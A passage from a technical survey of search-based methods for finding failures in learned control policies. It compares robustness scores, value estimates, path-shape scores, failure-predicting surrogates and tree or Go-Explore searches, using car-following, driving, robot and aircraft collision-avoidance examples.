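In a finite model, a better algorithm can remove this weakness. One alternative works backwards from the fail states, marking each unsafe state once. Its running time is at worst proportional to the number of transitions, but it is slow in practice because most models contain so many unsafe states. Schmalz and Jain's algorithm, iPI, starts with a candidate policy and changes it only where it finds unsafe states. Its worst-case running time is polynomial, growing no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. It matched TarjanSafe on the earlier benchmarks and scaled exponentially better on a version of the game Flappy Bird.

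Even in a finite model, these algorithms ignore how likely each outcome is, and a best-first search still can't get its heuristic estimates from the policy's neural network.

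## What can steer the search when the policy is a neural network?

A neural network has no readable program text, so researchers guide the search with scores computed from the rule under test, the policy's reward and value estimates, the path the policy takes, or records of earlier failures.

### How near a run comes to breaking the rule

Temporal logic is a formal language for requirements about time, such as "the gap must always stay above 2 metres". *Robustness* is a signed number that tells by how much a run satisfies or violates such a formula. It is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. For this rule, it is

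ρ = the minimum of gap(*t*) − 2 over all times *t* in the run.

Suppose the car-following example starts with a gap of 17.5 metres, and a badly trained network keeps the following car at a constant speed. In one run, the lead vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² for one second and then holds its speed. In the other, it brakes for all four seconds.

| Time | Gap if the lead vehicle brakes for 1 s | Gap if it brakes for 4 s |
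|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 17.5 m | 17.5 m |
| 1 s | 16.5 m | 16.5 m |
| 2 s | 14.5 m | 13.5 m |
| 3 s | 12.5 m | 8.5 m |
| 4 s | 10.5 m | 1.5 m |
| Robustness | 10.5 − 2 = 8.5 | 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 |

A search can now change the lead vehicle's behaviour a little at a time, keeping the changes that lower the robustness, until the robustness drops below zero. Similar rules apply to other formulas. "Eventually" takes the maximum over time, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "not" reverses the sign. HSF-SPIN's rules for protocols also turned a comparison between numbers into a difference, so robustness is the measure most similar to the old estimates. Computing robustness requires only a recording of the run, so it can be used with any policy. *NExG* (2022) applied it to systems with neural-network controllers.

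*Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. Seven numbers set the throttle over 50 seconds, and three set the brake. With full throttle at the first three of the seven throttle points and none afterwards, the car reaches at most 119.6 in the first 20 seconds, and the robustness is 0.42. With full throttle throughout, the robustness is −0.21, which is a violation. Robustness generally has kinks and local minima, because its definition uses repeated minima and maxima and the simulated system is complex. Most tools therefore minimize it by trial and error instead of following a gradient.

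Arjomandbigdeli and Zhou's team had a language model propose each new input. The prompt contained the earlier inputs and their robustness, the signal names, and the time at which the minimum occurred. This took fewer simulations on average than existing tools on 14 of 21 benchmark requirements. On six requirements, the language model typically found a violation with its first input, before it had any robustness values, so knowing the meaning of signal names such as "throttle" evidently helped more there than the robustness score.

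Robustness also hides information. Suppose the rule is "the gap stays above 2 metres and the speed stays below 30 m/s", and the car is doing 25 m/s with a gap of 8.5 metres. The margins are 6.5 for the gap and 5 for the speed. The robustness is the smaller of the two, 5, and it stays at 5 if the gap shrinks to 7.5 metres. *Average-based Robustness for Continuous-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (2019) calls this *masking*. It also criticizes the usual definition for letting a single moment determine the value of a whole run.

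An engineer can sometimes convert a margin in metres into a number of steps. Three seconds into the second run, the gap is 8.5 metres and is closing at 6 m/s. If the lead vehicle brakes at 2 m/s² and the car can accelerate at up to 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by at most 6*t* + 2*t*² metres in *t* seconds. Losing 6.5 metres therefore takes at least 0.85 seconds, or two half-second steps. This estimate is admissible, and here it is also exact. But like any measure of the gap, it does not account for what the network will do.

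### The policy's own reward and value estimates

In reinforcement learning, each episode's total reward can already serve as a score to guide the search, because failures tend to have low totals. This score helps least with well-trained agents, whose rewards are nearly always high, according to *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026). In Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, all successful tests return the same reward, so reward can't guide the search from them toward the few failures.

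Lin and his co-authors instead ask the tester which settings make the task hard, such as a high initial velocity in Cart Pole, and try those first. Otherwise they choose tests far from earlier ones. If a setting ranges from 0 to 1 and they have tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, the next test is at 1, which is 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, and the one after is at 0.5. This method doesn't need a score, but it depends on the tester's idea of difficulty.

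Many training methods also produce a *value function* *V*(*s*), an estimate of the reward the policy will collect from state *s* onwards. It is available in the middle of an episode, when the total reward is still unknown. *FAR* (2026), a method for retrying failed tasks, uses it to find the actions that led to a failure. For a block of *H* actions starting at time *t*, it computes

Δ*V* = *V*(*s* at time *t* + *H*) − *V*(*s* at time *t*).

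A sharp drop suggests that these actions made failure more likely. A search could use the same drop to decide which unfinished episode to continue.

A related function, *Q*(*s*, *a*), estimates the reward after taking action *a* in state *s*. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (2018) uses it to find *critical states*, where the policy greatly prefers a few actions to all others. One test labels a state critical if its highest *Q* exceeds its average *Q* by more than a threshold. If braking, holding speed and accelerating have values of 80, 20 and −10, the difference is 80 − 30 = 50. If all three lead to a crash and have a value of −100, the difference is 0, so the test overlooks a state where the car can no longer avoid crashing. *Adaptive Failure Search Using Critical States from Domain Experts* (2023) also warns that the test misses some dangerous situations, and proposes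 learning from people which states are critical.

More seriously, these estimates come from the same training as the policy. If the network has learned a high value for an action that causes a crash, the value stays high until just before the crash, and the search explores other states. Low values can also mislead. *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2019) generates scenes in which the agent's expected score is exceptionally low, but an optimizer constructs these scenes directly, so they may not be reachable in an episode.

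### The shape of the path

A policy can perform badly without coming near a forbidden state, for instance by driving in circles. *New Fuzzing Biases for Action Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Schuler and colleagues, 2024) scores a state by running the policy from it and examining the path. The setting is classical planning, where every action has exactly one possible outcome and the policy has to reach a goal.

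Let *s*₀, …, *s*ₙ be the states on the path, and let cost(*i*, *j*) be the cost of the policy's actions between *s*ᵢ and *s*ⱼ. Let *h*(*x*, *y*) be the estimated cost of the cheapest route from *x* to *y*, and *h*(*x*) the estimated cost from *x* to the goal. Each score is the largest value that any pair with *i* < *j* gives:

- Loopiness is cost(*i*, *j*) − *h*(*s*ⱼ, *s*ᵢ). It is high if the policy has travelled a long way but could easily return to where it was.
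- Detour is cost(*i*, *j*) − *h*(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ). It is high if there was a much cheaper way to get from the first state to the second.
- Surface is cost(*i*, *j*) − (*h*(*s*ᵢ) − *h*(*s*ⱼ)). It is high if the policy has spent a lot without getting closer to the goal.

Suppose a robot on an open grid has to reach a square three moves north of its start. It goes three squares east, one north, three west and two north, taking nine moves instead of three. The scores below use exact distances.

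| Part of the path examined | Loopiness | Detour | Surface |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 3 moves | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| First 7 moves | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| All 9 moves | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The surface score rises at once because the robot is moving away from its goal. The other two scores rise only when the robot turns back. They are equal here because the robot can reverse every move, but they would differ on a map with one-way streets.

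Eisenhut and Schuler's team used the scores for *fuzzing*, which means testing with many generated inputs, often made by randomly changing earlier ones. Their program takes random walks of up to five steps from states in its collection and adds the state where each walk ends. To choose each step of a walk, it runs the policy for at most 50 steps from every possible next state, then picks one of those states at random, favoring those with high scores. If the policy fails in any of these runs, the program picks one of the states from which it failed. In practice, *h* comes from a planning heuristic like the one that Kupferschmid and colleagues adapted for protocols.

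The measure was the percentage of collected states from which the policy could be proved to have acted worse than necessary. In 12 of 18 combinations of policy type and planning problem, at least one new score beat both an unguided walk and an older score, the total cost of the path. In a problem about unloading aircraft parts, the detour score reached 51.8%, compared with 41.7% for total cost and 35.9% for unguided walks. But in Floortile, the unguided walk reached 11.3% and no score exceeded 5.2%. Choosing the best of three scores after seeing the results also makes the new ones look somewhat better than they would in use.

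With exact distances, the detour and surface scores show precisely whether a path to the goal had a higher cost than necessary. But exact distances generally didn't improve results much over the estimates, and Eisenhut and colleagues doubt that more scores of this kind would help much. These scores are also harder to use in a driving simulator, which doesn't provide the cost of getting from one arbitrary state to another.

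### Learning from the failures of training

A policy usually fails thousands of times before it becomes good. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a network to predict the probability

*f*(*x*) = P(the agent fails, given starting configuration *x*).

The configuration might be the shape of a track or the initial position of a robot's joints. The finished agent fails too rarely to supply enough examples to train the predictor. Their simulated humanoid fell once in about 110,000 episodes, after only 300,000 episodes of training. So they trained the predictor on failures from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, and gave it the agent's stage of training as an extra input. To search, they drew many random configurations, ran the agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

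With the predictor, finding a failure of the median agent took 5 episodes on the driving task, compared with 1,000 for random testing, and 33 instead of 110,000 on the humanoid task. The reported reductions were 198-fold and 3,100-fold. The time savings were smaller because training the predictor took 5 minutes for driving and 70 for the humanoid. Including training, the search was 27 times as fast as random testing for driving and 61 times as fast for the humanoid.

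The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. Suppose the true failure probability is the difficulty of the configuration multiplied by the weakness of the agent. Early failures then show which configurations are difficult, and misestimating the agent's weakness does no harm, because it changes every score by the same factor. If the finished agent fails in a way that no earlier version did, the predictor has no examples of that failure to learn from.

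*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) turned this idea into a tool called Indago. A *surrogate* is a fast learned model that predicts the outcome of a test without running the simulator. Indago's surrogate learns from pairs of configurations and outcomes in the agent's training log, excluding the earliest episodes, when the agent acted almost at random. Indago also modifies configurations rather than only ranking random ones. It can start from a configuration that caused a failure in training, find which of its numbers most influences the prediction, and change that number in the direction that raises the predicted risk of failure.

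The surrogates were poor classifiers. On the Parking task, in which a car must reach a marked space without hitting parked cars, about a quarter of the failures the surrogate predicted were real (24% *precision*), and it recognized about a sixth of all failures (17% *recall*). The surrogates were still useful because random tests almost never fail. The table gives the average number of failures per 100 configurations.

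| Search | Parking | Humanoid | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random configurations | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Highest risk in a random sample (Uesato's method) | 13 | 1 | 5 |
| Indago, hill climbing from training failures | 13 | 3 | 11 |
| Indago, genetic algorithm from training failures | 27 | 4 | 42 |

Hill climbing repeatedly moves to the best nearby configuration, while a genetic algorithm combines and mutates a whole population. Biagiola and Tonella preferred hill climbing because the failures it found were more varied. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) later made variety a second goal of the search. *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) introduced STARLA, a tool that searches whole episodes instead of configurations. A separate procedure first groups similar states, and then a learned predictor guides a genetic algorithm toward faulty episodes.

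A weakness of the Indago results is that, on Parking, rerunning configurations that had caused failures in training produced 31 failures, more than either version of Indago did. A search that starts from known failures may find the same ones again.

### Predicting the whole episode

Indago's surrogate discards everything that happened between the start of an episode and its outcome. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DREAMTEST*, use those records as well. Their surrogate, DreamTest, is a *world model*, a network that predicts how a simulated world changes from step to step. It can run an episode on its own predictions, which researchers call imagining it, without the simulator or the real policy:

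1. DreamTest computes an initial internal state from the configuration.
2. It predicts the agent's next action, having learned to imitate the actions in the training log.
3. It updates the internal state, with some randomness, and predicts whether the episode ends at this step and whether such an ending would be a failure.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the episode has almost certainly ended or reaches a time limit.

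The score of one imagined episode is

*s* = the sum over all steps *t* of P(the episode ends at *t*) × (failure prediction at *t*).

Suppose an episode ends at step 1 with probability 0.2. If it continues, it ends at step 2 with probability 0.5, and otherwise at step 3. The probabilities of ending at the three steps are then 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If the failure predictions for those steps are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.3, the score is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.34. DreamTest averages this score over several imagined episodes. The average isn't a true probability, because Xu's team trained the network on more failures than the log would have supplied, so only the ranking of the scores matters.

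They tested the ranking on the same three kinds of task as Indago, calling the driving task DonkeyCar after its simulator. As the cut-off for predicting a failure moves down the ranking, recall rises and precision usually falls. The area under the precision-recall curve summarizes performance across all cut-offs in one number. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the failure rate.

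| Task and source of the outcomes | Failure rate | DreamTest | Best rival surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking, training log | 0.026 | 0.156 | 0.074 |
| Parking, rerun with the final agent | 0.014 | 0.120 | 0.061 |
| Humanoid, training log | 0.070 | 0.210 | 0.178 |
| Humanoid, rerun | 0.066 | 0.198 | 0.177 |
| DonkeyCar, training log | 0.115 | 0.393 | 0.263 |
| DonkeyCar, rerun | 0.128 | 0.422 | 0.304 |

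DreamTest had the highest average on every line, though its lead over the next-best method on Humanoid could be due to chance. All these areas are far below 1. On Parking, DreamTest's area is almost nine times that of random order, but most of the configurations it ranks as risky are still safe.

Imagining the episode mattered most where the outcome depended on a long interaction. When Xu's team stopped the imagined DonkeyCar episodes halfway, the area fell from 0.393 to 0.293. With no imagined steps, it was 0.131, little better than random order. Replacing the imagined episode with a simple classifier that used the world model's summary of the configuration halved the area on DonkeyCar but made almost no difference on Humanoid, where the initial pose largely determines whether the robot falls.

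They then gave each method 50 simulator runs and counted *novel* failures, those whose configuration matched no failure in the log. Each surrogate in the table is a group of ten models whose scores are averaged, paired with the search that worked best for it.

| Method | Parking | Humanoid | DonkeyCar |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamTest | 14.5 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| Strongest rival surrogate | 11.2 | 17.6 | 6.8 |
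| Random sampling | 0.5 | at most 4.0 | at most 0.7 |

DreamTest found 29%, 22% and 79% more novel failures than its strongest rivals, although the difference on Humanoid could again be due to chance. MDPFuzz, a fuzzer that runs every candidate in the simulator, found fewer than one novel failure on Parking and DonkeyCar. These counts are not comparable with Indago's because Xu's team ran each configuration once. Biagiola and Tonella ran each Humanoid and Driving configuration ten times and counted it as a failure only if the policy failed in more than half of the runs.

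At a failure rate of 12.8%, 50 DonkeyCar tests should produce about six failures, but random sampling also fell short here, finding fewer than one. The roads in the log were probably harder than those the random generator produced, so the large advantage over random sampling may depend partly on that generator.

The budget counts simulator runs but not training time. One DreamTest model takes about 20 minutes to train on Parking or Humanoid and an hour on DonkeyCar, so training ten models one after another takes between three and ten hours. Ranking 3,000 configurations afterwards takes about 30 seconds.

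A better surrogate didn't always improve the search. On DonkeyCar, the genetic algorithm guided by DreamTest found an average of 36.8 failures in 50 runs, but 33.0 of them were exact copies of failures in the log. The search had settled in a region where DreamTest correctly predicted crashes, so it kept returning the same ones. Less accurate surrogates sometimes did better because their errors let the search leave such regions. Ranking random configurations avoided this problem and found 12.2 novel failures.

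### When the training log is out of date

A label in the training log records what the agent did at that stage of training, and the finished agent may behave differently. Xu and colleagues reran most of the logged configurations with the final agent to find out how often its behavior differed from the label.

| Task | Configurations rerun | Recorded failures that passed | Recorded passes that failed |
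|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 4,547 | 71 | 20 |
| Humanoid | 10,658 | 439 | 406 |
| DonkeyCar | 5,162 | 227 | 291 |

The Parking log contains only 132 failures, so more than half of them were out of date. A surrogate that reproduced this log perfectly would send the search to many configurations that the agent has since learned to handle. On the other two tasks, new failures are about as common as new successes, or more common, which improvement alone cannot explain. Both simulators can give different results for the same configuration, so some of those labels probably changed by chance.

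In Uesato and colleagues' driving task, the test generator could produce fewer than 20 of the configurations that had caused failures in training. The final agents passed all of these but still crashed on other tracks. Outcomes recorded from earlier agents can be a rough guide to which configurations are difficult, but only a new run can show whether the present agent fails.

### Learned simulators that leave out the failures

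A world model can also predict ordinary behaviour accurately but be unable to predict failures. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied a published world model of ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. He rebuilt it from the recording its developers had released, which contains 200 seconds of simulated walking and no falls. He then trained policies in his rebuilt versions and tested those policies in a separate physics model.

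In the rebuilt simulators with a single network, at most one of 512 imagined episodes ended in a fall. In the physics model, the same policies fell in all 80 episodes. Even when Singh gave the single-network simulators the true history just before a fall, they predicted the fall within the next 0.2 seconds in only 0% to 12% of cases. A version with five output heads instead predicted a fall in every episode by about step 17, although one of the two policies trained in it stood still in the physics model and never fell.

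Singh's test was especially demanding because policies trained inside a faulty simulator learn to exploit its errors. The simulated states they reached lay 6.6 to 7.9 times as far from the training data as those reached by the developers' own policy. DreamTest is in a better position because its logs contain failures and its agents were trained in the original simulators. If it predicts a failure that isn't real, the search wastes only one simulator run. But if it cannot predict a particular kind of failure, configurations that cause it get low scores and the search may never run them.

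### Starting points instead of states

Best-first search needs a score for every state where it might continue an episode. Most of the scores above apply to something else.

| Score | What it ranks |
|---|---|
| Robustness | whole runs; for an unfinished run, only the margin so far |
| Total reward | whole runs |
| Value function | any state |
| Loopiness, detour and surface | any state, after running the policy from it |
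| Uesato's predictor, Indago and DreamTest | starting configurations |

The failure predictors with the best results are therefore the hardest to use in a step-by-step search. A DonkeyCar configuration describes only the road, so it cannot represent a car that is halfway off it. A Humanoid configuration describes the robot's joints and their speeds, but the log contains only starting poses in which every value is within 0.03 of that in a standard pose. A stumbling robot is far outside that range, so a prediction for it would be unreliable.

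When the search is over starting configurations, every test runs from the beginning, so the simulator never has to restore a saved state. But the tester can't change anything once the episode starts. In the car-following example, the search could set the initial gap and speeds, but it could not make the lead vehicle brake again after three seconds unless the configuration already listed all 20 of that vehicle's accelerations.

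## Which step-by-step searches have been run on learned policies, and what did they find?

A step-by-step search can go back to an earlier moment of an episode and continue it differently. Researchers have used four main kinds to test cars, aircraft systems and game-playing agents. Some closely resemble best-first search, but most of the published results concern hand-written controllers, so there is less evidence on neural networks than one might expect from the number of methods.

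### Backing up from a lost life

In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Martin Tappler's team tested neural networks that play Super Mario Bros. Their search tries to finish the level without consulting the network, using two moves, running right and jumping right. Each node is a state of the game, and each branch is one of the two moves. The search is depth-first and guided only by the fixed order of the moves. When Mario loses a life, the search backs up to the latest state with an untried move. It skips states it has already visited and stops when it reaches the end of the level.

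Suppose Mario is running towards a pit. If the search keeps him running, he falls in, and no move during the fall can save him. The search backs up one state at a time until it finds a jump that clears the pit. The state where this jump begins is a *boundary state*. It lies on a path that finishes the level, but a different move from it leads to a lost life. The search considers only two moves, so an agent that can also run left might still avoid the pit by turning back.

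After the search, the test program replays the recorded moves up to a boundary state and then lets the network play for 40 steps. The test fails if Mario loses a life. Each test was run ten times because the game and the agent can behave randomly. Some tests started a few steps before or after the boundary state. Others inserted every possible sequence of *k* moves just before it, which gives eight tests per boundary state when there are two available moves and *k* = 3.

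The team trained three agents with different sets of moves for 80,000 episodes each. In tests that started exactly at boundary states, the agent limited to the search's own two moves failed 10% of the time, and the agent with the most moves failed about 38%. Starting slightly off the boundary exposed failures at two boundary states where the exact starting points had shown none. The search took a few minutes on a laptop, and training took several days on a computing cluster.

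The comparison between agents may not be quite fair, because the two-move agent started from situations much like those in its own games. The main experiments also lack an obvious control, which is to start the agents at random points along the same path. These failures are not counterexamples in the policy graph, because the first moves of each path came from the search, and the network might never reach the state where those moves end by itself. They do show that the network can lose from a state where a way out exists.

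In *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (2024), Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues used the same search to repair policies. They collected examples of safe play near the states where an agent had failed, then trained the agent further on those examples. This removed most of the detected failures, while simply training for longer did not make the agents safer.

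### Growing a tree of traffic

A *rapidly exploring random tree* is a method from robotics for planning a path through open space. It repeatedly picks a random target and grows a branch toward it from the nearest point of the tree. *Rapidly-exploring Random Trees-based Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Tuncali and Fainekos, 2019) used such a tree to plan the movements of the vehicles around a simulated self-driving car. Each node stores the state of the simulation, including the internal state of the car's controller, so the simulator can resume from that node and simulate only the new stretch of driving.

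One round of the search works as follows:

1. Draw a random stretch of road and a random speed as the target for each of the other vehicles.
2. Find the five nodes from which the vehicles could best begin these stretches, simulate a short continuation from each, and keep the best.
3. Accept the new node if its cost is lower than its parent's. If the cost is higher, accept it only sometimes, and less often the larger the increase.
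4. Usually reject the node if it resembles earlier ones, unless its cost has fallen by more than 10%.

The cost is (1 + *s*)(*v*² + *t*²), where *s* is the share of the car's side that is hit, *v* is the relative speed at impact in metres per second, and *t* is the shortest time to collision in seconds. After a collision, *t* is 0. If there was no collision, *s* and *v* describe the collision that would have happened if nobody had changed course at the closest moment.

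With *s* = 0.2, a light touch at 1 m/s scores 1.2, a near miss with *t* = 1.5 and *v* = 4 scores 21.9, and a crash at 20 m/s scores 480. Lower scores rank higher, so the search ranks a near miss above a violent crash. Tuncali and Fainekos wanted collisions that the car could almost have avoided, because engineers can learn more from them.

One study compared a tree search with an optimizer that adjusts a fixed list of numbers describing the whole episode. In an open scene with two other vehicles, the optimizer did better, with an average final score of 12.5 against 17.7 (lower is better). In the second scene, three vehicles drove between the tested car and the one vehicle under the search's control. With at most 30 minutes per run, the tree search caused the tested car to collide in 11 of 100 runs and the optimizer in 2. The optimizer usually got stuck steering its vehicle straight at the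 car and hitting one of the three in between. This is a local minimum like those in the protocol searches, and the tree search escaped it more often because it kept other branches open.

The car under test followed simple hand-written rules for braking and steering, which Tuncali and Fainekos call naive. The results therefore give some evidence about the search but none about learned policies.

### Looking for the likeliest failure

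Nearly any car will crash if another driver swerves into it at the last moment. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, therefore looked for the most probable path to a failure instead of just any path. The search chooses the *disturbances*, meaning everything in the environment that is left to chance, such as wind or another pilot's decisions. It receives these rewards:

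- log *p* for each step, where *p* is the probability (or probability density) of the disturbance chosen;
- a bonus *R* if the run ends in failure;
- −*d* if the run ends without failure, where *d* is the miss distance, a measure of how close it came.

As with the step costs of −log *p* described earlier, the failing run with the highest total is also the most probable one. In the car-following example, the collision after four brakings has a total of −12.0 without the bonus, and the more probable collision after ten steps has a total of −6.8. The bonus *R* has to be large enough to rank collisions above harmless runs. A run with two brakings and 18 steps at constant speed that misses by 3 metres has a total of −10.9, which is higher than the four-braking collision's total unless *R* is more than 1.1.

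The search is a form of *Monte Carlo tree search*, which estimates how good a choice is by playing out many runs from it. Lee and colleagues tested a program whose internal state was hidden, so they could not save or restore it. They controlled the seeds of the simulator's random number generator instead. Each seed fixes the disturbance for one step, so a list of seeds identifies a state, and replaying the list from the start returns to it. Each node in the search tree is such a list, and each branch adds a different next seed. Every run starts from the beginning anyway, so the replay takes no extra simulation.

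At each node, the search follows the seed *x* with the highest value of

*Q*(*x*) + *c*√(log *N* / *N*(*x*)),

where *Q*(*x*) is the average total reward of the runs that continued with *x*, *N* is the number of visits to the node, and *N*(*x*) is the number of times the search has tried *x* there. The second term favours seeds that it has seldom tried. Suppose that after 100 visits one seed has an average of −20 from 60 tries and another has −30 from 4 tries. With *c* = 10, the scores are −17.2 and −19.3, and the search stays with the first. With *c* = 100, the value that Lee and colleagues used, they are 7.7 and 77.3, and it switches to the second.

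There are far too many seeds to try them all, so the search adds a new one at a node only while the number already tried there is below 0.5·*N*^0.85, where *N* is the number of visits to the node. This allows about 25 seeds after 100 visits. When it reaches a node that is new to the tree, it completes the run with random seeds and updates the averages along the path.

The system under test was a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. A failure was a near mid-air collision, defined by the same distance limits as in the opening aviation example. The search found failures in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft, using 2,000 runs per encounter. Random simulation found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters.

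Most of these were very unlikely. In one, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds the simulated pilots took to react, so one began its climb from below the other. But the search also found a real design flaw. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and with three aircraft, each could receive contradictory messages from the other two. All three then held the same climb rate and flew towards one another. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it.

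Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side on the same seeds and rewarded the search when only one of them failed. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 paths on which only ACAS X failed and 39 on which only TCAS did. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Trajectory Predictions in Flight Management Systems* (2020) applied a similar tree search to software that predicts an aircraft's flight path. The search found more failures than random simulation or the *cross-entropy method*, an optimizer that repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the best results so far. The failures it found were also more severe and more likely.

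### A pedestrian crossing

*Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koren, Alsaif and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to a car approaching a crosswalk. At every step, the search chooses six numbers per pedestrian, which set the pedestrian's acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The paper compared tree search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose these disturbances. The network improves over many complete episodes, without building a tree or going back to earlier states.

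| Scene | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, 4 m away | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians | 1,610 million | 1 million |

Koren and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the steps that tree search did. By their own figures, that is true in the first and third scenes, but in the second it needed 43%. They also multiplied the average tree search run by 100, to represent the effort needed for confidence in the result. A single run found a collision after an average of about 4.9 million, 18,500 and 16 million steps in the three scenes. In the second scene, one tree search therefore needed less than a fortieth of the steps that reinforcement learning did, although it only had to find a collision,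 not the most likely one.

Reinforcement learning found more likely collisions in all three scenes. Part of its advantage came from the sensor errors, which tree search never reduced exactly to zero. Without these errors, tree search's reward in the first scene improves from −131 to −71, close to reinforcement learning's −62.

The car used the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula for following traffic, adapted to stop for pedestrians in the road. In the second scene, the search found that the car ignored people until they had stepped off the kerb, a weakness that a designer could fix. In the other two scenes, the pedestrian was to blame. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that the method tends to find unavoidable failures and to keep finding the same kinds of failure. They found a wider range of failures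 by adding knowledge about driving to the reward.

*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) cites work by Julian, Lee and Kochenderfer that applied adaptive stress testing to neural networks controlling a system from camera images.

### Returning to stored cells

Reward that arrives only at the end of a run gives the search little guidance. The log *p* terms can even lead the search away from failure, because a good system fails only after a series of unlikely events. A miss distance helps, but a tester may not have a suitable one. Koren and Kochenderfer (2020) tried to do without it in *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore*. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that had set records on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player must complete several tasks before receiving any reward.

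Go-Explore is the closest of these methods to best-first search. It keeps a pool of cells, each with the sequence of disturbances that led there. It picks a cell, returns to it, and continues with random disturbances, adding any new cell it reaches to the pool. If it reaches a cell already in the pool by a path with a better score, the new path replaces the old one, much as A\* updates a state when it finds a shorter route.

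A cell's score is its estimated value multiplied by a factor that is larger for cells the search has seen and chosen less often. With Koren and Kochenderfer's settings, the factor is about 1.15 for a cell seen nine times and chosen four times, and about 4.5 for a cell seen once and never chosen. The search picks a cell at random, with probability proportional to its score, whereas A\* always picks the best state. A chosen cell stays in the pool, because there are always more disturbances to try.

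In the original algorithm, a cell is a compressed description of the game's state. Koren and Kochenderfer wanted a method that works when the simulator's state is hidden, so they defined a cell by the step number and the rounded value of the latest disturbance. A pedestrian who has been running for two seconds therefore shares a cell with one who has been standing still if both make the same small movement at the same step. The search keeps only the path with the better score, so it can miss failures, as with the cells described earlier. It doesn't report false ones, because it replays the whole sequence from the start.

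The tests used three versions of the crosswalk scene, each lasting five seconds. Only the easy version included the distance between the car and the pedestrian in the reward.

| Version | Decisions per run | Go-Explore | Tree search | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 50 | found failures | found failures | found the likeliest failures |
| Medium | 50 | found failures | found likelier failures | found none |
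| Hard | 100 | found failures | found none | found none |

The medium and hard versions start from the same positions and differ only in how often the search makes a decision, which is every 0.1 seconds in the medium version and every 0.05 in the hard one. This doubles the depth of the tree. The extra depth made tree search fail, while Go-Explore did about as well as on the medium version after the scores were adjusted for the extra steps.

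The failures Go-Explore found were not the most likely ones, so Koren and Kochenderfer added a second stage. They trained a neural network to improve on the failing run, starting from its last step and gradually moving the starting point back to the beginning. This stage found more likely failures in every case, including when the first stage was tree search or reinforcement learning, but its training batches were ten times as large as the first stage's. The adapted Intelligent Driver Model again controlled the car, so only the tester used a neural network.

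### A\* and neural policies

I found no study that runs A\* or greedy best-first search on a neural policy in a simulator, though a more thorough literature search might find one. The closest work uses finite planning models, where states are easy to save and recognize. Jain and colleagues' 2025 testing method first finds paths on which a trained network reaches a fail state, then determines from which states along those paths failure was still avoidable. For the second step, they tried LAO\*, a relative of A\* for problems with uncertain outcomes and loops. Schmalz and Jain report that TarjanSafe, a depth-first algorithm, was the most effective in that study.

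In their 2026 experiments, Schmalz and Jain tested small networks with two hidden layers of 64 units, on models with up to 80 integer variables. Their algorithm iPI decided almost every state within a second. They also tried testing the network's preferred action first in each state, but this gave no advantage over the order in which the model listed the actions, and the extra sorting slowed the search. These searches test whether *any* policy could avoid failure, so they also branch over actions that the network would not take.

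Greedy best-first search and neural networks do meet in planning, but with the roles reversed. In *Scaling Up without Fading Out* (2025), the network guides a search for the goal. The search ranks an action *a* in state *s* by

π(*a*|*s*)·*V*(*s*) / (1 + *H*),

where π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the network gives the action, *V*(*s*) is its value estimate, and *H* measures how undecided it is. The formula doesn't carry over directly to a search for the network's own failures. Once the policy is fixed, there is no choice of action left to rank, and the search has to choose among the environment's moves, about which π gives no information.

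Returning to chosen states has also been used to train networks. Tsai, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero*, restarted practice games from positions with high *regret*, meaning that the network's evaluations from that point on had differed widely from the final result. This method raised a strong small-board Go network's win rate against the program KataGo from 69.3% to 78.2%. Restarting from positions sampled uniformly at random brought no improvement.

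A tester could also use regret, because it picks out states where the value function is confidently wrong. Regret can be calculated only after a game has ended, but Tsai and colleagues also trained a network to estimate it for positions the program considered during a game without reaching them. A search for failures could use a similar network to estimate how promising a new state is.

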